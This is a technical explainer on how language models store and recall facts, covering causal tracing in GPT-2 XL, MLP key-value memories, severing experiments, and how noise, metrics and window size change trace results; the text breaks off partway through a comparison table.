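# Where language models hold facts: causal tracing, early MLP layers and the evidence beyond English

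## Transformers, stored facts and what "localised" means

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a moderately large English model predicts "Seattle". The model learned this fact in training, when an optimisation procedure adjusted its numerical weights to improve its predictions on ordinary text. Which parts of the network supply "Seattle", and are they the same parts when the prompt is in Turkish?

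The best-known answer for English comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which found that GPT-2 XL's recall of a fact depends most on feed-forward layers in the lower and middle part of the network, at the last token of the subject's name. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) ran the same kind of experiment on three multilingual models, with Turkish among the prompt languages, and found a similar pattern in two of them. Both results are easy to overinterpret, because "the fact is in these layers" can mean several different things.

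### Facts as triples

Experiments on recall use a narrow kind of fact that Meng and colleagues call a factual association. They write it as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). The prompt gives the subject and relation and stops before the object. If the model continues with the right object, researchers count it as having the association. They normally discard the prompts it gets wrong, because those involve no recall to locate.

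The same triple can be worded in different ways, and the order of subject and relation can vary. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the example "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where most of the relation comes before the subject. A Turkish prompt about the Space Needle might start with the subject and attach a case ending to it, as in "Space Needle'ın bulunduğu şehir", roughly "the city where the Space Needle is".

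### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the Seattle prompt becomes nine tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. The subject ends at "le", the last subject token, and much of the evidence about factual recall concerns what happens at that position.

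The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B has 36. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. A nine-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore produces a grid of 288 hidden states, and tracing a fact means finding which of them matter.

Every layer has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron", also called a feed-forward layer). Each adds its output to what is already there:

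h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is a token's hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output. The formula omits some rescaling steps.

The attention layer moves information between tokens. For each token it computes weights over the tokens available to it and adds up information from them in those proportions. In GPT-style models only the token itself and earlier tokens are available. So the hidden state at "le" can contain something about "The Space Need", but nothing about "is in the city of". Whatever the network computes about the Space Needle at that position, it computes without any input from the relation. (In the Merkel prompt this restriction mostly disappears, because "mother tongue" comes first.)

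An MLP layer transforms each token's vector separately, without using the vectors of other tokens. If an MLP layer at "le" responds to the full name "Space Needle", an attention layer must already have brought information from the name's earlier tokens to that position.

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so a hidden state equals the token's initial vector plus every attention and MLP output up to that point, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Researchers can therefore alter one layer's contribution and leave the earlier ones in place, although later layers then compute from a changed input. A hidden state in a late layer also mixes the outputs of many layers, and nothing in it marks which layer contributed what.

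### Logits and probabilities

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final prompt token ("of") into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where z(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the example from Hase and colleagues, "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.

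An experiment can measure the effect of an intervention in logits or in probabilities. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but the effect on the probability depends on its starting value. Adding 2 to the logit of "Seattle", with all other logits fixed, raises its probability from 0.1% to about 0.7%, or from 30% to about 76%. Two studies of the same network can therefore rank its components differently just because one reports logits and the other probabilities. Adding the same amount to all logits, however, changes no probability, so a component that raises the logit of "Seattle" along with all the others can look more important than it is when the effect is measured in logits.

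### Decoder-only, encoder-decoder and multilingual models

GPT-2 XL, Llama and Qwen are decoder-only models. They have a single stack of layers, and information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. An encoder-decoder model has two stacks. The encoder processes the whole input, and each token there can draw on tokens to its left and right. The decoder then produces the answer, and its layers have an extra part, cross-attention, which brings in information from the encoder's output. Writing c(l) for that contribution, the decoder update becomes

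h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + c(l) + m(l)

Google's mT5 is an encoder-decoder model. "Early layer" means something different in it, because every encoder layer comes before every decoder layer. The restriction at the last subject token also doesn't apply in the encoder, where the hidden state at "le" can depend on the relation wherever it appears in the sentence.

The architecture also limits which prompts can be used. mT5 can fill a gap anywhere in a sentence, but a decoder-only model can only continue from the end, so for their decoder-only models Fierro and colleagues kept only the sentence templates in which the object comes last. This rules out many ordinary ways of stating a fact in Turkish, which normally puts the verb at the end.

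Language models differ in their training text as well as their architecture. English-centric models, such as GPT-2 XL, were trained mostly on English. Multilingual models were deliberately trained on many languages. mT5 covers 101, EuroLLM 35 and XGLM 30, and all three include Turkish. Llama is harder to classify because it can work in many languages but was trained on less multilingual text.

The language of the prompt is another variable, separate from the choice of model, since one can give EuroLLM an English prompt or Llama a Turkish one. A difference between GPT-2 XL in English and EuroLLM in Turkish could therefore come from the model or from the language. Heimersheim and Nanda show how to vary one thing at a time, using the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the prompt's language, though the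 model may recall "Rome" using the same components in both cases. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" keeps the language fixed and locates the components that process the landmark.

### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

There was a reason to suspect the MLP layers before anyone traced a fact through GPT-2 XL. They hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noticed that their formula closely resembles that of a memory. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer computes

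MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the token's vector, K and V are weight matrices, and f is a simple function that, in the model they studied, replaces negative numbers with zero. Call row i of K a key, k(i), and row i of V a value, v(i). The same formula then reads

MLP(x) = Σ f(x · k(i)) v(i)

The layer compares x with every key and gives each key a coefficient, which is positive if the key matches and zero if it doesn't. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its key's coefficient. If some key matched the vector for "Space Needle" and its value pushed the prediction towards "Seattle", that pair would amount to a stored fact. A layer typically has four times as many pairs as the vector has entries, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Newer models such as Llama 3 use a gated MLP layer with an additional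 matrix, but its output is still a weighted sum of values.

To see what the keys match, Geva and colleagues picked 160 keys at random from a 16-layer model trained on English Wikipedia text. For each key they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns the passages shared. They found at least one for every key. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", a key in layer 13 to text ending in a time range, and a key in layer 16 to text about television shows. Patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly shallow, often just a shared last word. Patterns based on topic or meaning became more common from layer 10 upwards.

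The evidence for the values was less clear. The researchers checked how often a value's top-ranked word was the word that followed the key's best-matching passage. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate climbed to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In at least 68% of cases, a layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every one of its values, so no single key-value pair determined it.

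This is good evidence that MLP layers detect patterns, but much weaker evidence that they store facts. The experiment did not test facts like the Space Needle's location, and the values made sense as predictions only in the upper layers, whereas the decisive MLP layers in GPT-2 XL are lower. Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may encode their content in a different format, which a direct translation into vocabulary words would miss. They may well be right, but no one would have predicted the GPT-2 XL finding from their results alone.

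According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Dai and colleagues later coined the term "knowledge neuron" and claimed that the keys and values store knowledge as well as simple patterns. Meng and colleagues adopted a looser version, in which the key is the whole pattern of activity across an MLP layer's neurons and the output matrix maps that pattern to a value, so no single neuron has to represent the Space Needle.

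### Three meanings of "localised"

Suppose that the mechanism Meng and colleagues propose is correct for the Space Needle and involves only one MLP layer. Attention layers assemble the name at "le". An MLP layer somewhat below the middle of the stack responds to the name and adds content that favours "Seattle". The hidden state at "le" keeps that content through the layers above, until attention copies it to "of", where the model predicts "Seattle". Even in this simplified version, there are three answers to the question of where the fact is.

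An activation can *carry* the information. The hidden state at "le" does so in every layer from that MLP layer until the copying, and the hidden state at "of" does so afterwards. The last hidden state always carries the answer, since the prediction comes directly from it, but that doesn't mean the fact is stored there. Researchers often look for information by training a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a property from a hidden state. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the prediction changes.

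A component can *compute* the answer, meaning that its input identifies the Space Needle and its output favours "Seattle". Testing this requires intervening on that component's output specifically. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between restoring a component in a damaged run, which shows whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, and damaging it in an intact run, which shows whether it is necessary. If two components can each supply "Seattle" alone, each is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other can still supply the answer.

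Such redundancy seems to be common. Hochman and colleagues took 2,000 correctly answered prompts for each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and searched for minimal sets of layers that the subject's vectors must pass through for the model to answer correctly. The sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding as one. For roughly four facts in five, a different, longer set also worked. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". Their experiment only partly supports this criticism, because it intervened on whole layers and so cannot separate the MLP contribution from attention. It is also unclear whether the models use the alternative routes without intervention. The claim that recall skips layers fits Qwen (79% of the main routes) much better than Llama (33%).

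Finally, a weight matrix can *store* the association. Weights persist between prompts, whereas activations exist only while the model processes a prompt. The obvious test is to edit a matrix and see whether the fact changes. A successful edit shows that a place *can* control the output, but not that the place is necessary or unique. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied the model Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer). They searched for the best possible edit at 16 heads that probing had linked to truthfulness. The edit made answers about as truthful as fine-tuning without that restriction did, but edits at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. The numbers do not transfer to editing facts in MLP layers, because the study edited attention heads and targeted truthfulness rather than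 a particular fact, but the reasoning still applies. Hase and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis about facts: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

The same fact may also depend on different weights in different tasks. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports finding such task-dependent subsets of parameters in four OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models.

Evidence for one meaning of "localised" therefore need not support the others. A hidden state may carry "Seattle" because a much earlier layer wrote it there. An MLP layer whose output restores the answer may only be reformatting information from elsewhere, in which case the association is stored in other weights.

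The gap is widest when comparing languages. Suppose the same MLP layer is decisive for both the English and the Turkish prompt. That layer contains thousands of key-value pairs. Both prompts might produce nearly the same vector at the last subject token and match the same keys, so editing the English fact would change the Turkish answer too. Or each prompt might match different keys in the same matrix, and the Turkish answer would not change. A map of which layers matter could look identical in both cases.

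## The original causal-tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL

The claim that language models recall facts in their middle MLP layers goes back to an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Meng and colleagues presented the experiment at NeurIPS in 2022, after releasing an earlier version as a preprint, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (2022). Their method, causal tracing, corrupts the model's representation of the subject's name so that the model loses the answer, then restores one internal state and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

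### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally, and the researchers save every hidden state and every MLP and attention output.

In the corrupted run they add random noise to the subject before the first layer. Each token starts out as an embedding, the vector that the model looks up for it, and the noise goes onto the embeddings of all four subject tokens: "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The words "is in the city of" stay intact, so the model can still tell that the prompt asks for a city, but it has mostly lost track of which landmark the prompt is about. Every entry of every subject vector gets its own random number:

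h*(0) = h(0) + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3σ

Here h(0) is the original embedding, h*(0) is the corrupted one, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. Noise of this size drowns most of the signal. The original embedding accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the result, since 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1. With noise of only one standard deviation, Meng and colleagues found, the clean and corrupted runs differed too little for a useful trace. They repeated the procedure with ten draws of noise per prompt, so that no single unusual draw could decide the outcome. (Other researchers have since objected to Gaussian noise as a way of removing a subject.)

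In the restored run the subject is noisy again, but the researchers overwrite the hidden state at one token and one layer with the one saved from the clean run. They don't interfere with the computation after that. Suppose they restore the state at "le" after layer 15. Layer 16 then starts from a clean vector at "le", but its attention still draws on damaged vectors at "The", "Space" and "Need". If "Seattle" becomes likely again anyway, the restored vector must have contained enough about the Space Needle to make up for the damage elsewhere.

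The researchers do this for every token and every layer in turn. For a nine-token prompt in a 48-layer model, a full map takes 432 restored runs for each draw of noise.

### Total and indirect effect

Two differences between probabilities summarise the runs. Write p for the probability that the model gives to the right object.

TE = p(clean) − p(corrupted)

IE(i, l) = p(restored at token i, layer l) − p(corrupted)

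The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect (IE) is how much that probability rises when one hidden state is restored to its clean value. The indirect effect usually lies between zero and the total effect, but it can fall outside that range. For example, it is negative if the restored state is so inconsistent with the corrupted states around it that the correct answer becomes even less likely than with the noise alone.

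For the Space Needle prompt in GPT-J, a 28-layer English model with 6 billion parameters, Hase and colleagues report that "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. If restoring the MLP outputs at "le" across ten layers raised the probability to 0.401 (a number invented for illustration), the indirect effect would be 0.401 − 0.001 = 0.400. Hase and colleagues also divide the indirect effect by the total effect to get the share of the lost probability that the restoration recovers, which in this example would be 0.400/0.922, or about 43%.

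Meng and colleagues average both quantities over prompts about many different facts. Because prompts differ in length, they group tokens by role: the first, middle and last subject tokens, the first token after the subject, any later tokens before the final one, and the last token of the prompt. The averages for "last subject token" therefore combine "le" from the Space Needle prompt with the final token of every other subject's name.

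### Results over 1,000 statements

The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset Meng and colleagues built to test model edits. They let GPT-2 XL continue each prompt and kept the cases in which it generated the right object before any other capitalised word. They then used all the text before the object as the prompt, including any words the model had added. They sampled 1,000 of these prompts.

Letting the model write part of the prompt makes the text fluent, but it can also reveal the answer. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that they list as known to GPT-2 XL. Some ended in phrases such as "plays the sport of ice" (answer: hockey) and "in the field of quantum" (answer: physics). Eight contained the word "not", so the object counted as correct made the sentence false.

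On average, GPT-2 XL gave the correct object a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. These predictions were much less confident than GPT-J's "Seattle". Nearly a third of the probability remained after the noise was added, presumably in part because of prompts like the hockey one.

The table gives the largest average gains. The last row comes from the preprint's appendix, which reports the probability after restoration (16.5%) instead of the gain.

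| What the researchers restored | Token | Peak layer | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | last subject token | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten adjacent MLP outputs | last subject token | 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | last subject token | not given | 1.6 |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | last prompt token | 32 | about 8.0 |

The top row is the discovery. A single vector, at a token well before the end of the prompt and about a third of the way up the network, recovers on average 47% of what the noise destroyed. (The preprint's appendix gives a smaller gain for this vector, 6.5 points. That is almost exactly the MLP figure, so it may be a slip.)

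A hidden state mixes the contributions of attention and MLP layers, so Meng and colleagues also restored the two kinds of output separately. Restoring the output of just one layer had almost no effect, which they took as evidence that the information builds up over several layers. They therefore restored ten layers at a time, from four below the labelled layer to five above it. The MLP peak at layer 17 was measured with the clean MLP outputs of layers 13 to 22 all restored.

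The 8.7 comes from restoring a single vector and the 6.6 from restoring a window of ten, so the two aren't directly comparable. The 6.6 for MLP outputs can be compared with the 1.6 for attention outputs, because both use the same window at the last subject token. Restoring the MLP outputs there recovered about four times as much, which is the main restoration evidence for the MLP layers.

Meng and colleagues tested whether restoring the last subject token matters only because it is the last token to receive noise, so everything after it is undamaged. They added noise to the token after the subject as well. The effects shrank somewhat, because the added noise also disrupted the relation, but they remained concentrated at the last subject token, and the MLP layers still stood out there.

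### The early site and the late site

The map of hidden states has two regions with large effects. The early site is the lower and middle layers at the last subject token, and the late site is the upper layers at the last token of the prompt.

A late site had to exist, since restoring the last token's final hidden state always restores the original answer completely. The experiment adds that most of the effect there comes from attention, which peaks at about 8.0 points, higher than the MLP peak of 6.6 at the early site. So the experiment shows that MLP layers matter more than attention layers at the last subject token, but not that they matter more for recalling facts overall. Attention matters more at the end of the prompt, where it plausibly brings in information gathered at the subject token.

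In the preprint, Meng and colleagues described the early site as "knowing" and the late site as "saying". Their opening example uses no noise. They copied hidden states, one at a time, from a prompt about the soccer player Megan Rapinoe into a prompt about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. At both sites, the copied state could change O'Neal's predicted sport from basketball to soccer. The example covers only one pair of athletes, but it suggests that the two sites are not simply by-products of random noise.

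### Severing the MLP layers

Restoring the clean MLP outputs shows that they contain information that helps the model answer, but the MLP layers may not have done any essential work on that information. A more telling test is to give the model a clean hidden state and prevent the MLP layers from processing it.

Meng and colleagues first recorded what every MLP layer at the last subject token produced in the corrupted run. They then restored one hidden state at that token, as before, but froze the token's MLP outputs at the recorded values, so later MLP layers could not respond to the restored state. Attention still worked normally. Comparing the indirect effect with and without this "severing" shows how much of a state's effect passes through later MLP layers.

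Restored states in the lowest layers lost much of their effect when the MLP layers could not respond, whereas states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The change comes around layer 18, in the middle of the network. In the key-value terms of Geva and colleagues, a low-layer state acts like a key, which is useless until an MLP layer has responded to it, while a higher-layer state already contains the resulting value.

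*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, applied the severing test to attention as well, using 501 facts in GPT-J. Restoring attention outputs at the last subject token had a strong effect in the earliest layers, so restoration alone would have made attention look important there too. However, severing the attention layers did not shift the curve. The researchers suggest that this early attention combines the parts of the subject's name. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats both kinds of severing on Google's Gemma-2-2B and selects layers 3 to 10 for editing because the gap between their effects is largest there.

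Restoring clean MLP outputs helps bring the answer back, and a clean low-layer state has little effect when the MLP layers are severed. Together, these results make a considerably stronger case than either does alone.

The case still has gaps. An MLP layer frozen at its corrupted output still adds whatever it computed for the garbled name, which may push the model towards a wrong answer. The experiment also freezes the token's MLP layers as a group, so it cannot show which of them matters for a given fact. And the word "recall" goes a little beyond the evidence. If the middle MLP layers only identified what the tokens "Space", "Need" and "le" refer to, and some later component supplied "Seattle", low-layer states would still depend on those MLP layers and severing would give much the same results.

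### The hypothesis

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that GPT-style models hold factual associations in MLP layers in the middle of the network and retrieve them while processing the last token of the subject.

In the proposed mechanism, several middle MLP layers each add properties of the subject that the model memorised in training. These additions accumulate until attention copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

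In the Space Needle prompt, the relation comes after the subject, so the MLP layers at "le" can't look up the city specifically. If the mechanism is right, they have to retrieve several facts about the Space Needle, perhaps that it is a tower, that it is in Seattle and that it opened in 1962, and the model has to select among them later. Early MLP layers that "store the fact" would then store facts about a subject, and the relation would be used elsewhere.

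The three parts of the hypothesis are not equally well supported. Both restoration and severing support the choice of MLP over attention. The last subject token stands out clearly in the averages, though some individual facts do not follow this pattern. The range of layers is the least precise part, because each measurement covers ten layers. All of this evidence comes from changing activations, so Meng and colleagues went on to change the weights directly with their editing method, ROME.

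They added a bolder conjecture that any middle MLP layer could equally well store any fact, such as the Space Needle's location. They based this on a finding by Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) that swapping neighbouring layers in BERT barely changes its behaviour. Hase and colleagues cite the same work for nearly the opposite point, that one cannot swap a transformer's layers *arbitrarily* without greatly damaging it. Both readings can be true, but then the finding supports interchangeable neighbours much better than it supports a whole middle range in which position doesn't matter. BERT also isn't a GPT-style model. Causal tracing doesn't settle the matter, because it measures where existing facts take effect and not where else they could have been stored.

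### What "early" means

Meng and colleagues call the MLP layers in their GPT-2 XL result middle layers. They use "early" for the site, in contrast to the late site at the end of the prompt. Later discussions often say that facts are in "early MLP layers", which is a misleading summary of the result.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" numbers the layers from 0 to 47, so layer 15, the sixteenth of 48, is a third of the way up. The best MLP window, layers 13 to 22, runs from just over a quarter of the way up to just under half. The paper applies ROME at layer 18, which it describes as the centre of the MLP effect. These layers are all in the lower half of the network, but 13 layers come before the first of them.

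The word "early" fits some other models better. In GPT-J, according to Hase and colleagues, ROME and its successor work by editing layers 4 to 9 of 28, which is proportionally lower than in GPT-2 XL. Layer 15 may be at quite different relative depths in different models, so it is usually safer to compare layers as fractions of total depth.

### What the averages hide

The averages are in raw percentage points, so they give more weight to facts the model is confident about. A prompt like GPT-J's Space Needle example can add up to 92 points to the sum, while one whose answer starts at 5% can add at most about 5, even if the restoration works perfectly. The average map could therefore show a clear pattern that holds for only some of the prompts.

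Saynova and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL with separate sets of prompts for different ways of arriving at an answer. The exact-recall set used well-known subjects, and the model had to give the correct answer under at least five wordings, with no sign of a shortcut. The shortcut set used invented names, so there was no fact to recall. For example, the model answers that the made-up "Hirashima Hideyoshi" is a Japanese citizen, evidently because of how the name sounds. The guesswork set used obscure subjects and answers that the model gave under only one wording. The last set used ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word was not a fact.

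The researchers traced 1,000 prompts of each kind and measured the share of the lost probability that each restoration recovered. Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. The shortcut prompts had no decisive location. For guesses and ordinary sentences, the upper layers at the last token mattered most, while exact recall had a much smaller peak there. When the researchers mixed recall, shortcuts and guesses in roughly equal parts, the middle-layer MLP peak reappeared, even though the shortcuts and guesses, which made up two thirds of the prompts, did not show it when traced separately.

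This partly supports Meng and colleagues' finding. The pattern they described appears where the model seems to remember a fact and is absent where there is nothing to remember. But a similar average can come from a set of prompts in which most answers have another origin. Of the 1,209 known CounterFact prompts, Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 as possible shortcuts and counted about 478 as likely exact recall. For 22 prompts the total effect was negative, so noise on the subject made the "recalled" answer *more* likely. Some of these were worded like "In [X], the language spoken is a mixture of", which the model completes with English or German whatever X is.

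These counts are rough because the filters detect only whether a shortcut was available, not whether the model used it. GPT-2 XL may well have memorised the nationality of someone whose name also suggests it. The exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL also come from only 191 different facts. Saynova and colleagues say that reproducing the average with a mixture does not prove that the original average came from one.

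Individual facts can also depend on a different token, as several cases published by Meng and colleagues show. For the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", not "Player". For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", it is "Mitsubishi", and restoring the state at "Electric" could lower the probability of the right answer. This makes sense if a model can identify the company before the name is complete. The case of Madame de Montesson is weaker evidence of recall, because the model seems to derive her place of death mostly from "Madame" and may only be inferring it from a French title.

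The peak layer also varies from fact to fact. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J with a window of five layers and found that many peaked outside layers 4 to 9, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. They called a fact concentrated if no more than three layers besides the peak reached half of the peak's effect, and only 74 of the 652 facts met this test. Some of the spread is an artefact, because the size of the restoration window shifts the peaks. Still, a typical fact in GPT-J has a broad peak, and not every fact peaks where the average does.

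Causal tracing can point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the Space Needle's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 18 with "is located in downtown" and to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three wordings about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 16, 12 and 20. They conclude that causal tracing is a poor guide to where knowledge is, which seems too strong for five prompts that they picked to demonstrate a software tool. All five peaks fall in the broad middle region that Meng and colleagues had identified, and a small disturbance can move the highest point of a nearly flat curve by several layers. But another example in *KnowledgeDebugger*, Elon Musk's birthplace, peaked at layer 7. A single trace is therefore weak grounds for assigning a fact to one layer, which is a problem for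 any method that has to choose a layer to edit.

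## How noise, measure and window size change a causal trace

Rewording a prompt can move the peak of a causal trace, and so can changing the experiment. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject, measured probabilities and restored ten MLP layers at a time. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied all three on the same model, GPT-2 XL. How they corrupted the subject affected the middle-layer MLP peak most.

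### Replacing the subject instead of adding noise

Instead of adding noise, a researcher can replace the subject of the prompt with another one, which Zhang and Nanda call symmetric token replacement. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves its activations, then runs it on "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", for which the right answer is Kyoto. If copying one activation from the first run into the second raises the probability of "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that every activation has a counterpart, and they must have different answers.

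They assembled 145 such pairs from the prompts of Meng and colleagues and ran each pair in both directions. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts, compared with 27.0% in the original experiment. For each kind of corruption, they restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time.

With noise, the original result came back, as a clear peak near layer 16. With replacement, there was hardly any peak in that region, whether they measured probabilities or logits. They also tried windows of three and ten layers, and across window sizes the noise peak was two to five times as high as the replacement peak. The smaller GPT-2 large showed the same contrast. (The first three layers also have large effects, but Zhang and Nanda set these aside because GPT-2's first MLP layer strongly affects the output on any task.)

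### Why the two corruptions disagree

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur otherwise. A noisy embedding is not the embedding of any word, so every later layer processes input unlike anything in its training. If the subject is instead replaced with another, the input is still ordinary text, and the model names a different city.

Zhang and Nanda's evidence for this comes from a different task. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the prompt. On normal prompts, these heads give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attend to "John" in the same way. Adding noise to the second "John" instead makes them split their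 attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Zhang and Nanda then restored a group of earlier heads that steer the copying heads, which recovered all of the lost logit difference after replacement but only 49% of it after noise.

So noise can damage the mechanism that uses a piece of information as well as remove the information. That doesn't explain the result for facts, because noise made a restoration look weaker in the name task but makes the MLP restoration look stronger in factual recall. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and say they are not claiming that the noise results are illusory or inflated. Noise also doesn't always give the sharper peak. When they traced addition and subtraction in GPT-J, the peak from replacement was up to four times as sharp.

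Another possible explanation is that the two corruptions test for different things. Noise removes nearly everything about the subject, including that it is a famous building, while replacement removes only what distinguishes the two subjects. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of prompts asking which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between these prompts can't find components that handle political leaders in general, because those components do the same thing in both runs. If the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL partly identify what kind of thing the subject is, restoring them would help after noise but do little after replacement. The noise peak would then be real, but some of it would be unrelated to Paris. That would weaken the claim that these layers store the fact, because a layer that supplies "Paris" for one landmark and "Kyoto" for another should also stand out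 under replacement.

The worry about unnatural states applies to patching generally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common interventions (subject noise was not among them) and found that all three push activations away from their natural distribution. Such a shift is harmless if, for example, it adds a vector v to the activation h and the next weight matrix W maps v to zero, because then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. It is harmful if it produces the expected answer by activating a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary input.

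Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such cases by planting hidden routes in four models. The routes were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but some interventions succeeded only by activating them. The distance between the altered activation and normal ones was a poor guide to which interventions did this. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons that were active outside their normal range. In the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one specialised search method on a grammar task. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are mildly reassuring for causal tracing, but the tasks were subject–verb agreement, pronouns and the name task with John and Mary, none of the experiments added noise to a subject, and the check can miss an abnormal combination of individually normal neurons.

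For facts, a more relevant control comes from *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026). In mixture-of-experts models, each MLP layer contains many smaller networks ("experts"), and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers added the usual noise to the subject in Qwen3-30B-A3B, then restored the contribution of one expert in layer 44 of 48 at the last prompt token. This raised the right answer's lead over a chosen wrong answer by 0.463 logits on average, while a contribution taken from a different fact lowered it by 0.032. If noise merely put the model in a strange state that any normal activation could repair, the other fact's contribution should also have helped. The experiment does not directly test the early site, because it restored activations only at the end of the prompt, but the same control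 would be worth running there.

Noise is still used partly because it works on any prompt, while replacement needs matching pairs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds noise of three standard deviations. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacement, and warn that the model can recover the right answer by itself with only slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. This sensitivity makes it hard to do equal damage across models or languages.

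### Probabilities and logits

Suppose that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, and let d be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The softmax function then simplifies to

p(Paris) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Restoring an activation that adds 2 to d raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.0025 to 0.018 if the corrupted run had d = −6, but from 0.27 to 0.73 if it had d = −1. On a map of probabilities, the same contribution would barely show in the first case and would stand out in the second. When the corrupted model is far from the right answer, a probability measure can therefore miss an activation that raises d substantially.

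This complicates the comparison between noise and replacement, because replacement leaves the model much further from the right answer. On Zhang and Nanda's prompts, the right answer leads the partner's answer by 6.85 logits on average. Since they used each pair in both directions, the right answer starts a replaced run 6.85 logits behind on average. Suppose that restoring an activation recovers 30% of the lost difference. After replacement, d rises from −6.85 to −2.74, and the probability in the two-answer model rises by 6 points. If noise had left the model with no preference between the two answers, the same 30% would raise d from 0 to about 2.1 and the probability by 39 points. The probability measure could therefore explain some of the gap between noise and replacement, but not all of it, because the replacement peak is also weak in logits.

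Probability is an even worse metric for detecting components that *hurt* the right answer. In the name task, the right name has an average probability of only 0.03 after replacement, so a harmful attention head can lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda detected both known harmful heads using the logit difference, but one of them did not stand out from the other heads when they used probability.

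The measure also affects which token looks important. They added up the MLP effects over all layers of GPT-2 XL and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
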